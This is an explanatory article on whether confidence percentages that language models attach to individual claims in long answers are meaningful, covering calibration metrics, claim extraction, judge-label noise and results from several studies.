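# Probabilities attached to individual claims in long AI-written text, and whether they mean anything

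## What does it mean to put a probability on a sentence?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It can produce numbers as readily as words, so a user can ask it to mark each statement in a long answer with a confidence figure, such as "(85%)". An inline probability is a confidence figure placed next to the claim or sentence it concerns. A claim is a single statement that somebody can check as true or false by itself, and one sentence may contain several. Inline probabilities are attractive because models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and a reader who cannot check everything would like to know where to look first.

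An invented answer about the Suez Canal shows the format:

> The Suez Canal opened in November 1869 (97%). It runs for about 193 kilometres between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea (92%). Verdi composed *Aida* for the opening ceremony (70%). Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956 (98%).

The sentence about *Aida* contains a common mistake. The opera premiered in Cairo in December 1871, two years after the canal opened. The other sentences are true.

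Some people already ask AI models to rate individual claims. Claude Tips' *Ask Claude to Rate Its Own Confidence*, a page on an anonymous advice site for users of Anthropic's Claude models, gives a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for every claim or recommendation, plus an explanation for anything below 7. In its sample output, general advice on database connections gets 9 and a specific setting gets 5, and the page says readers will know "exactly which parts to trust and which to verify". A prompt specification from synaptiai also offers percentages and a threshold, and one of its examples asks about treatments for depression and keeps only those that the model puts at 80% or more. *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, includes standing instructions that ask for a scale of words from "unlikely" to "almost certain", with numbers where they help. *Subscripts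 for Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that human writers put a percentage in subscript after their own statements, arguing that spelling out "I assign 35% to" reads clumsily.

Some products attach numbers that look like inline probabilities but measure something else. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, a documentation page for programmers using Gemini models, describes confidence scores between 0 and 1 for segments of an answer, though the list of scores is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later. A sample in a developer's forum post, *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store?*, has two scores, 0.954 and 0.977, for a single segment. Each score expresses confidence that one source supports the claim, not the probability that the claim is true, so a claim with two sources can have two scores. If the source is wrong, a false sentence can get a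 high score. The publisher Elsevier avoids this ambiguity in Claim Radar, a feature described in *Research with confidence*, which counts the sources that support a claim, contradict it or give a mixed response, and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built an agent that searches the web, writes reports and scores its confidence as it goes. They say the score reflects how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion and does not directly estimate the chance that the final answer is correct, but they still grade it against correctness. In a search trace they print, about the investor Duan Yongping, the score rises from 3 to 8 after the agent opens a document, although the document's printed text is the same single line that the search results had already shown.

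Two other groups are explicit that they want the probability of truth. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to add a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, and they define it as the estimated probability that the sentence is factually correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, who ask a model for separate claims with a figure on each, write the target as

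v ≈ Pr(the claim is true | the question, the claim),

where v is the stated figure. That is the natural reading of "(70%)" after a sentence, and the one to hold the figures to.

### Four things a meaningful figure might have to do

Someone who suspects the 70% in the canal answer is meaningless could have any of four complaints, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

The most familiar complaint is that one claim can't show whether a probability such as 70% is right. Verdi did not write *Aida* for the ceremony, but 70% could still be a good figure for the claim that he did, since it leaves room for the claim to be false. The figure can only be checked across many claims. About 70% of all the claims given that figure should be true. This agreement between stated probability and frequency of truth is called calibration, and it depends on which collection of claims is checked.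 Suppose a model gives every claim 80%. Two-thirds of its claims are dates, and 95% of those are true; the rest are anecdotes, and half of those are true. The 80% is exactly calibrated over the whole collection, but it is too low for the dates and far too high for the anecdotes.

The figures might also have to fit together. Suppose the canal answer went on to state that President Nasser nationalized the canal in July 1956 (99%). That claim includes the plainer one that Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956 (98%), so giving it a higher probability would break the rules of probability. Figures are coherent if they follow such rules, whether or not they match the facts, so a consistent piece of fiction could carry perfectly coherent figures. Another rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%. Meyer and colleagues tested something close to this by asking separately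 for the chance that the same fixed answers were correct and the chance that they were incorrect. The two questions did not always imply the same chance of being correct.

A third complaint is that the number carries no information about the model. People often write "90% sure" online, and a model could learn to put such phrases where people put them, even if nothing inside it distinguishes what it has learnt well from what it is making up. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found some evidence for this worry in *Navigating the Grey Area*, where they added phrases of certainty and doubt to trivia questions for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It got 42% right when the prompt continued with "I'm certain it's", and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". In a popular training dataset, phrases of certainty tended to appear in questions and phrases of uncertainty in answers, so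 the model may have been imitating how people use them. But the model was reading these phrases, not writing them as it would an inline probability, and the models tested are now old, so the result is grounds for suspicion but little more.

In *Do you even have a system prompt?*, a LessWrong discussion of standing instructions for chatbots, one commenter objects that "put probabilities on claims" and similar requests produce play-acting at objectivity and no improvement. The commenter admits that this is mostly a prejudice, backed by a little experimentation. Asking the model whether its percentages mean anything does not settle the question, because whatever process produced them presumably produced the model's explanation too. In *Tip*, a forum post that recommends requesting confidence scores from ChatGPT, the chatbot's reply describes its percentages as "a heuristic internal signal" and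 gives that explanation a probability of about 90%.

Finally, a probability might have to help readers judge the sentence it is attached to. A well-calibrated 70% is of little use if one reader thinks it means that 70% of the sentence is right and another thinks it measures the strength of the sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Augenstein (2026) used interviews and a survey of 1,000 people, and found that they hold "diverse, ambiguous interpretations of AI confidence". Probabilities that are far too high or too low can still be useful if the sentences most likely to be wrong reliably get the lowest ones.

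### Three ways to obtain a figure

The simplest way to put a probability on a sentence is to have the model state its confidence in its output, as a number or in words. This is called verbalized confidence. *PIE* (2025) reprints two prompts for this from 2023 work by Tian and colleagues. One has the model give an answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100% in the same response. The other is used after the model has made its guesses, and has it give only the probability that each guess is correct. For long text, Zhang and colleagues similarly have the model either write sentences and scores together or score a finished text one sentence at a time. The method takes little compute and works with commercial models whose internals users can't access.

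A second source is the token probability, which readers normally do not see. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. These are hard to combine into a probability for a whole claim. If a sentence has twenty tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.12, which would be much too low as a confidence in a simple, true statement. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but the result still depends on phrasing. For example, probability is split between "opened in 1869" and "received its first ships in 1869", although both give the same year. One way around this is to show the model its own claim, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

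The third way, resampling consistency, is to generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness, and count how often they support the claim. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question, so their score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Finer scores need more answers, and in long text another model usually has to work out which sentences in differently worded answers make the same claim. This takes computation, and Zhang and colleagues report that their written scores came 20 times faster than a method of this type. A more basic limit is that the score measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model that has absorbed the *Aida* story may repeat it every time.

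The three ways may not agree about a given sentence, and a label doesn't always show which one a researcher used. In the 2022 work that introduced the term, "P(True)" means the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Meyer and colleagues, who had no access to token probabilities, use the same term for a number that the model writes in a second reply.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Yuan and colleagues credit Lin, Hilton and Evans with first teaching GPT-3, in the same year, to write calibrated confidence levels beside its answers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a model tuned to follow instructions for its confidence could work better than reading its token probabilities. *When Should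 a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) summarizes later studies as finding that reliability depends strongly on how one words the request and extracts the figure.

### Scoring ten claims

Suppose a long answer contains ten claims, eight of them true. (In real prose, separating the claims and deciding which are true is hard.) Three writers each assign a probability to every claim. Writer A gives all ten 80%. Writer B gives the true claims 99% and the false ones 60%. Writer C also gives the true claims a higher probability, but only 30%, compared with 20% for the false ones.

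| | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure on the eight true claims | 80% | 99% | 30% |
| Figure on the two false claims | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.128 | 0.60 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.40 |
| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping claims by stated confidence. Writer A gives every claim 80%, and 80% of them are true, so the ECE is zero. Writer B gives 99% to eight claims, all true, and 60% to two claims, both false. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.60, and weighting each by its share of the claims gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128. The result depends on the grouping. If all of B's claims go in one group, the average confidence is 91.2% and the accuracy is 80%, so the ECE falls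 to 0.112 even though the claims and their probabilities are the same.

Discrimination is the degree to which true claims get higher probabilities than false ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Eight true and two false claims make sixteen pairs. Writer A gives both claims the same probability in every pair and scores 0.5. B and C give the true claim the higher probability in every pair and score 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so C's strange numbers don't lower C's score.

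The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Writer A's score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16, and Writer B's is (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.072. When claims are grouped by stated probability, the score equals exactly the score from giving every claim a probability equal to the overall share of true claims (here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating true claims from false ones. A has no penalty and no credit. B and C both get the full credit of 0.16, but B's penalty is 0.072 and C's is 0.40.

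The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's real probability gives the best expected score for a fixed claim. If the real probability is p and the writer states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q equals p. For a claim the writer believes at 80%, stating 80% costs 0.16 on average, and exaggerating to 99% costs 0.196. Not every sensible-looking formula works like this. If the penalty were the plain distance between figure and outcome, the same writer would expect 0.32 for stating 80% and only 0.20 for stating 100%, so the formula would reward bluster. The words "for a fixed claim" matter as well. The leftover term p(1 − p) shrinks as claims become more certain, so a writer who is free to choose what to say can improve the score by saying only what is obvious.

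ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A writer who knew which two of ten claims were false could still put 80% on all ten and get an ECE of 0, the best possible score. ECE also doesn't penalize incoherent probabilities. Suppose two of A's ten claims, all at 80%, are a statement and its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so if seven of the other eight claims are true, the ECE is still 0, even though the pair's probabilities add up to 160% instead of 100%.

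So a writer's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reader choose which sentences to check. A reader with time to check two of Writer A's ten claims has to pick blindly, and will catch both errors one time in 45. With B's or C's text, the reader can catch both by checking the two claims with the lowest figures. B's figures can still mislead, because a reader who trusts everything above 50% will accept the two false claims. But anyone with a record of how B's or C's past claims turned out can correct the figures, for example by reading C's 30% as "almost certainly true", as long as new claims resemble the old ones. Such a record can't help a reader separate Writer A's true claims from the false ones, because A gives every claim the same figure.

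## How can anyone tell whether a figure was right?

To check inline probabilities, someone has to decide which claims in a text are true and compare those verdicts with the figures. Both steps are harder than they sound. Suppose another invented answer about the Suez Canal introduces the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps and continues:

> He founded the company that built the canal, later led a French attempt to dig another across Panama, and died in 1904 (70%).

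Lesseps did found the company and did lead the attempt in Panama, but he died in 1894. Two of the three facts are true.

### From a sentence to a set of labels

Most researchers follow some version of the procedure in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested biographies written by chatbots. Human annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Other annotators looked for each fact in Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to judge, because ChatGPT's averaged 4.4 facts each and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The work cost about $4 per biography, so AI models now usually do the splitting and judging. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), models extract the claims, run a Google search on each one and judge it against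 the results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this method, with GPT-5.

The Lesseps sentence splits naturally into three claims, but a different splitter could make "the attempt was French" a fourth, which would raise the share of true claims from two-thirds to three-quarters. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no clear end. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York eventually yields the claim "California exists". They ran several extraction methods on the same 396 chatbot answers, and in one of their tests, 7,420 claims came from VeriScore's prompt and 27,717 from a method called DnD. Song and colleagues' annotators saw another method turn one sentence into "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two more claims that overlapped with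 these. Such padding raises a text's measured accuracy even though the text hasn't changed.

Each claim must then make sense by itself. It is easy to change "He died in 1904" to "Ferdinand de Lesseps died in 1904". Metropolitansky and Larson give a harder example. A sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. If a splitter extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find Smith opposing regulation of something else, and the true statement is then labeled "false". Their method, Claimify, extracts nothing from a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. They also compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that included all the missing context. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. In some of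 these cases the extra context probably just helped the search engine find the right page.

The next step is to find evidence for or against each claim. A good biography of Lesseps would support two of the claims and contradict the date of death. A weaker search might return a page on the Panama Canal that mentions both Lesseps and 1904, the year the United States took over the works, and a careless judge might accept the date. Often the evidence doesn't settle whether a claim is true. When Song and colleagues had three people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3% and left 42% undecided. The researchers then combined the last two groups as "unsupported". The share of claims that were true could be anywhere from 55% to 97%, so a model that had given each one a 90% probability might have been well calibrated and still have looked very overconfident.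 Min and colleagues explicitly define their labels as support from a chosen source and don't claim to measure truth in general.

Some statements can't be checked, such as Song and colleagues' example "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which VeriScore skips. Skipping it is sensible when measuring factual accuracy, but if the model had given that sentence a probability of 80%, the figure would go unchecked.

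The last step is to match labels to figures, which is simple if the model gave a figure for each claim. For token probabilities, *LitCab* (2023) traces each claim back to the words it came from and combines the probabilities of those tokens. The Lesseps sentence has three labels but only one written figure, 70%, and tracing the claims back to their words can't divide that figure among them.

### The whole sentence, or a share of it?

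The 70% could be the probability that the whole sentence is true, or an estimate of how much of it is true. Suppose the model's real probabilities are 99% for the company, 95% for Panama and 50% for the date of death. The whole sentence can't be more probable than its least probable claim, so the first reading allows at most 50%. If the three claims are independent, the probability is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 47%. On the second reading, the figure should be the expected share of true claims, which is the average of the three probabilities, about 81%.

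| | Whole sentence true | Share of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| Figure that matches the model's real probabilities | 47% | 81% |
| What the labels show | 0 | 0.67 |
| Squared error of the stated 70% | 0.49 | 0.001 |

So 70% is far off as the chance that the whole sentence is true, but almost exactly right as the expected share of its claims that are true. Copying the sentence's figure onto each claim looks neutral but assumes the second reading. The gap between the two readings also widens with length. If every claim has a 95% chance of being true and the claims are independent, a sentence with 4.4 claims has about an 80% chance of being entirely true. For a biography with 35 claims, about the average for ChatGPT in Min and colleagues' data, the chance is 17%. The expected share of true claims is 95% in both cases.

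*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this ambiguity in scores for whole answers by replacing the single figure with a distribution, so that a model can be "x% confident that this answer is y% correct" for several values of y. For the Lesseps sentence, the probabilities above give a 47% chance that all three claims are true, 50% that exactly two are, and 3% that only one is. The paper's measure, ECE-M, calculates the ordinary calibration error separately for each level of correctness, such as each grade from 0 to 5, and averages the results, giving more weight to more common levels.

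ECE-M treats the levels as unrelated categories, so it ignores whether a wrong prediction was one grade off or five. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between expected and actual correctness, and the two measures could disagree. On questions that ask for lists, having a model grade its answer repeatedly gave a worse ECE-M than a simpler baseline (42.8 against 25.2, where lower is better) but a better correlation (21.9 against 16.8). The models they tested, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but later researchers took up the measure.

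Zhang and colleagues are among them, and their work shows how easily the two readings are confused. Their sentence scores are meant as probabilities of truth, but their fact-checker grades each sentence on a scale, and the training and tests reward scores close to that grade. If the Lesseps sentence gets a grade of 7 out of 10, the ideal score is 7, even if the model puts the chance of an error in the sentence at 100%. A reader who takes that 7 as a 70% chance that the sentence is true would be misled, even though the model did what its training rewarded.

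Measured calibration also depends on whether the unit is a single claim or a whole answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares the same confidence scores claim by claim and averaged over each answer. For biographies by Mistral-7B, a small open model, one type of score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 24.8% on single claims and 8.3% on whole answers. Averaging lets a figure that is too high offset one that is too low, so a low error on whole answers doesn't show that the figure for a particular claim is reliable.

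### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a model marks 1,000 claims 95%, and exactly 950 of them are true. The judge gets 10% of labels wrong at random, so it rejects 95 true claims and accepts 5 false ones. By its labels only 860 claims are true, and a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident by nine percentage points. If the real share of true claims is p, the labels show

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

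If 10% of labels are wrong, for true and false claims alike, the errors cancel out in a group of claims that is 50% true. They matter much more at the top of the scale, because even a group in which every claim is true will appear only 90% accurate. In a group of 1,000 claims of which 950 are true, 140 will be labeled "false", and 95 of those will actually be true. Adjusting the model to match these labels would teach it to write 86% where 95% was right.

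An error rate of 10% is plausible even for human judges. When Min and colleagues had two annotators label some of the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which system had written the text. If the error rate is known, the true share of correct claims can be calculated from the labels as (0.86 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.95. But estimating the error rate takes a sample of reliable labels, and the formula assumes that judges accept false claims at the same rate as they reject true ones, which is rarely the case. Min and colleagues found that when ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as supported. If only 900 of the 1,000 claims are true, a lenient judge that accepts all of those and half of the false ones will label 950 as true, making an overconfident model appear perfectly calibrated.

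Checking inline probabilities requires correct labels for individual claims. FActScore's automatic version has a well-known error rate below 2%, but that is the error in a system's overall score, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. Labelling ChatGPT's facts at random would have given a score of 50%, only 8.3 points from the human annotators' 58.3%.

Wrong labels also hide how well the figures separate true claims from false ones. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid judges by setting tasks with exact answers. They calculate that 10% random label errors would reduce a perfect AUROC of 1 to 0.90 if true and false claims were equally common. If 95% of the claims are true, a formula from *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and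 colleagues, 2025) puts the measured AUROC at only 0.66, because most of the claims that the judge labels false are true. A judge with a given error rate is therefore less useful for testing the figures when more of the text is true.

Random errors by the judge pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 but, on average, leave the better method ahead. Santilli and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when the judge's errors are correlated with the confidence scores. Their main example is length. Researchers often graded short answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, and some of these measures favour shorter answers. Multiplying token probabilities also gives shorter answers higher confidence. The two biases reinforced each other, so the confidence score looked better than it was. Answer length alone, used as a measure of uncertainty, did fairly well under word-overlap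 grading but came last when AI judges supplied the labels.

Santilli and colleagues recommend AI judges, which agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, but they warn against using the same model as both judge and source of confidence. A model that has learned the *Aida* story may give it a high probability and then, as judge, mark it correct. They add that good judges make few errors, which limits the problem, and a judge that reads outside evidence should be safer than one that relies on memory.

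The damage can still be large enough to matter. Suppose there are 60 true claims and 40 false ones, and half of each group is marked 90% and the other half 60%. These figures are useless for telling true claims from false ones, so their AUROC is 0.5. If the judge wrongly accepts 10 of the 20 false claims marked 90% and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC rises to 0.62, which makes the figures look informative when they aren't.

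### Which claims belong together?

Even with perfect labels, a single outcome can refute only a figure of 0% or 100%, but it is still evidence about other figures. A claim marked 95% is six times as likely to be false if such claims are true 70% of the time as if they are true 95% of the time. If the 95% figure is right, about five in a hundred such claims should be false, and ten or more would be false only about 3% of the time. So a hundred claims are roughly enough to raise doubts about a model whose 95% really means 90%. This assumes that the claims are independent. If a biography confuses two people with the same name, a dozen claims may all be false for that one reason, so a hundred claims from three biographies are much weaker evidence than one from each of a hundred biographies.

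Whether a figure counts as right also depends on which claims are pooled, as with the dates and anecdotes in the earlier example. Accuracy can differ widely between groups. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported 80% of ChatGPT's biographical facts about well-known people but only 16% of those about obscure people. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) adjusted confidence scores for claims in biographies until the scores were well calibrated overall, but they were still poorly calibrated within subgroups, such as biographies of men or of women. Including the subgroups in the adjustment improved calibration within them without spoiling it overall, though this requires choosing the subgroups in advance.

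No pool is correct for every purpose, so the choice should depend on what the reader will do with the figures. A pool can be split until each group contains a single claim, but then only 0% and 100% would count as calibrated. Someone reading one long answer wants to know which of its claims to check. Amit and colleagues note that a model can get a high AUROC over a large pool by giving higher confidence to everything in easy answers than to everything in hard ones, even if it can't separate true claims from false ones within any single answer. They therefore also calculate AUROC using only pairs of claims from the same answer, which is much closer to what that reader needs.

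### When more than half the figures are 95%

Models also tend to use very few different numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked models to classify short texts and state their confidence from 0 to 100. On a standard set of film-review sentences, the open model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half of its figures were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also relied heavily on a few values. Choosing one label per text is simpler than annotating a long answer, but if models repeated inline probabilities in a similar way, a reader would see dozens of claims marked 95% and couldn't tell which to check first.

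This repetition can make calibration easier to measure, because a researcher can collect every claim marked 95% and count how many are true, without choosing arbitrary groups. But it also leaves few possible cut-offs for someone who wants to keep only the most reliable answers. With Qwen's figures, discarding the least confident 23.6% of the film-review answers left 97.9% accuracy. To reach 98%, a user had to move to the next available cut-off and discard 39.7%.

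These gaps can also distort comparisons between methods. A common test plots accuracy against the share of answers discarded and measures the area under the curve. Many researchers join the points with straight lines, which credits a method with cut-offs it doesn't have. Merdjanovska and colleagues used steps instead, and the ranking of five methods changed. Resampling consistency, with only four samples per question, fell from first place (0.808) to last (0.683). Token probabilities, which take many different values, scored 0.723 either way.

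Their remedy averages the figures the model could have written, weighted by the probability of each digit. If a model writes "95" but had an 80% chance of starting with 9 and a 20% chance of starting with 8, with 5 as a certain second digit, the average is 93. On the film reviews, this turned eight distinct values into 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of answers. The method requires access to token probabilities, and it mostly just separates answers that had the same written figure. Across four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

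## Do the figures that models write track accuracy?

When a model isn't asked for probabilities, its wording is a poor guide to its errors. In tests from November 2026, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. Written probabilities are worth the clutter only if they do better than that. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from models with no training in giving probabilities, which are also the models most users have.

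### Sentence scores from small models

Zhang and colleagues trained models to score their own sentences, and also measured how well the models did this before this training. They asked for a paragraph of facts about each of many subjects from three collections. WildHallu contains subjects that people had raised in conversations with chatbots, Bios contains 183 people with Wikipedia pages, and PopQA includes people, cities, films and companies. GPT-4o graded every sentence from 0 to 10 against Wikipedia or search results. Two people also graded 312 of the sentences. GPT-4o's grades had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of the two people's grades, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with each other.

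A rank correlation compares two orderings. On the scale of 100 used below, it is 100 if sentences with higher confidence always have higher grades, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta:

| Source of the confidence score | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model directly for scores | 9.1 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Asking it to rate each sentence, with the paragraph as context | 13.4 | 10.8 | 18.3 |
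| Probability of the token "True" | 15.8 | 17.3 | 23.1 |
| Resampling consistency | 56.8 | 63.8 | 62.5 |

The result in the last row came from a method called LUQ. The model's behaviour therefore contained a good deal of information about which sentences were wrong, but the numbers the model wrote reflected hardly any of it.

Judged by calibration alone, the directly prompted scores would have looked better than resampling on WildHallu. Their calibration error was 6.0 on the ECE-M measure, against 21.5 for resampling, and their Brier score was also better (10.8 against 14.5, on the same scale of 100). But their rank correlation was only 9.1, so they were almost no help in choosing which sentences to check. They were probably just near the right level on average, like Writer A's 80%. On the other two collections, the same kind of prompting gave calibration errors of about 24.

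Google's Gemma-2-9B, another small model, did better. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to rate each sentence, the correlations were 35 to 40, compared with 50 to 69 for resampling. Both models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards. They also often failed to write scores in the requested format, so trouble following the instruction may explain part of their poor results.

### Claims instead of sentences

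Ratings look more informative when each covers a single claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested seven open models from three families on biographies and two broader collections of factual questions. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and search results. The smallest model in each family rated each claim from 0 to 10, and these ratings had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the model and the subject. Resampling gave AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.84.

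Llama-3-8B was one of these models, and its AUROC on biographies was 0.71. If about half of its claims were true, that would correspond to a rank correlation of roughly 37, far above the 10.8 for its sentence ratings in the other study. The two studies used different prompts and different samples of people, so the gap isn't only due to rating claims instead of sentences. Still, it suggests that one study's result for "written confidence" isn't a fixed property of the model.

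The calibration of these ratings depended heavily on the subject. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B had an ECE of 3.5% on the LongFact collection and 41.5% on biographies. This could happen if the model rated almost every claim highly, and most of its LongFact claims were true but many of its biographical claims were false. A user who had tested the model on LongFact would have been badly misled about its calibration on biographies.

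Across the seven models, calibration was consistently worse for single claims than for whole answers, but for written ratings the difference was sometimes small. Llama-3-8B's ECE on biographies was 26.8% per claim and 25.7% per answer, and Mistral-7B's was 44.5% and 41.4%. Nearly all of these two models' ratings were probably too high, so averaging them cancelled out little of the error, and the whole-answer ECE still revealed the poor calibration.

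The study also suggests that false claims tend to be details that the model leaves out of its extra answers, more than details that it contradicts. A written rating may miss this clue. The study's better resampling score counted how many of the extra answers supported a claim. A variant ignored answers that didn't mention the claim and compared only those that supported it with those that contradicted it. For Llama-3-8B's biographies, this lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.64.

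Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, using larger commercial and open models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Afterwards, each model saw one claim at a time and chose one of six phrases, ranging from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)" in steps of 20 points.

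The AUROC of these choices was between 0.58 and 0.69. Checking whether ten other answers supported the claim raised it to between 0.67 and 0.79, and did better than the written choice for every model on both sets of questions. Five extra answers were nearly as good as ten. When the researchers discarded the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims with the least support from its other answers, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%.

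The written choices were sometimes better calibrated than resampling. GPT-4o's ECE on biographical claims was 0.09, against 0.15 for resampling, and Llama 4's on the science and geography questions was 0.06, against 0.17. The two Gemini models did much worse, with errors between 0.21 and 0.28. The six-point scale probably hurt all the models somewhat, since it has no option for 90% and gives many claims the same figure.

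Bouchard and colleagues also asked the models about whole sentences, which allows a test of the ambiguity in the Lesseps example. These are the results for biographies:

| Model | Claims supported | ECE on claims | Sentences supported | ECE on sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 0.21 | 46% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.23 | 46% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.17 | 35% | 0.46 |
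| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.09 | 53% | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 0.12 | 41% | 0.34 |

The models' figures seem to have barely fallen from claims to sentences, though they should have fallen sharply. If Gemini 2.5 Flash was overconfident at every point on the scale, its figures averaged about 93% for claims and 91% for sentences, while its accuracy fell by 26 points. GPT-4o and Llama 4 apparently lowered their figures by several points, but not nearly enough. A percentage after a full sentence is therefore much less trustworthy than the same percentage after a single claim, at least if the reader takes it as the chance that the whole sentence is true.

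The sentence figures were also less useful for finding errors, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.67. Noisy labels may partly explain this. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels, and when GPT-4o regraded a sample, the two agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. Anything missing from the Wikipedia article was also labelled wrong, which exaggerates overconfidence.

### What changed by 2026

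Newer models can write confidence figures that track accuracy far better, at least when the answer is short. Results on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, roughly show the change. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, and an ECE of 69.3%. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence figure in the same response, and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 and ECEs of 2.9% and 4.8%, respectively.

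Resampling was also no longer ahead, scoring 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet with three extra answers per question. So few extra answers give only coarse scores, but the more serious problem was that all three sometimes repeated the original mistake. This happened on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

These tests used only 99 questions, and with so few errors the AUROCs could easily have come out several points higher or lower. The labels also needed considerable correction. The automatic grader had marked "Hazell" wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell", and it had rejected the correct answer that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles because the reference said ten. Fixing such cases and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. But Meyer and colleagues inspected only the answers that the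 grader had marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers it had accepted.

The figures also depended on how the researchers asked for them. DeepSeek's figures were nearly calibrated when it wrote them alongside its answers, but when it judged the same answers in a second reply, its average figure was 77.6%, well below its accuracy. Rewording the second request, or asking for the chance of being wrong, changed the figures by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. A user who checks every answer below 80% would check a slightly different set after a harmless change to the prompt.

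For long text, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence figure on each claim. This is close to the inline format, but it produces a list rather than prose. Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia without access to the figures. The researchers then checked the 20 claims it had marked as contradicted and overturned 15 of those verdicts. After this check, the evidence supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and left 12 undecided.

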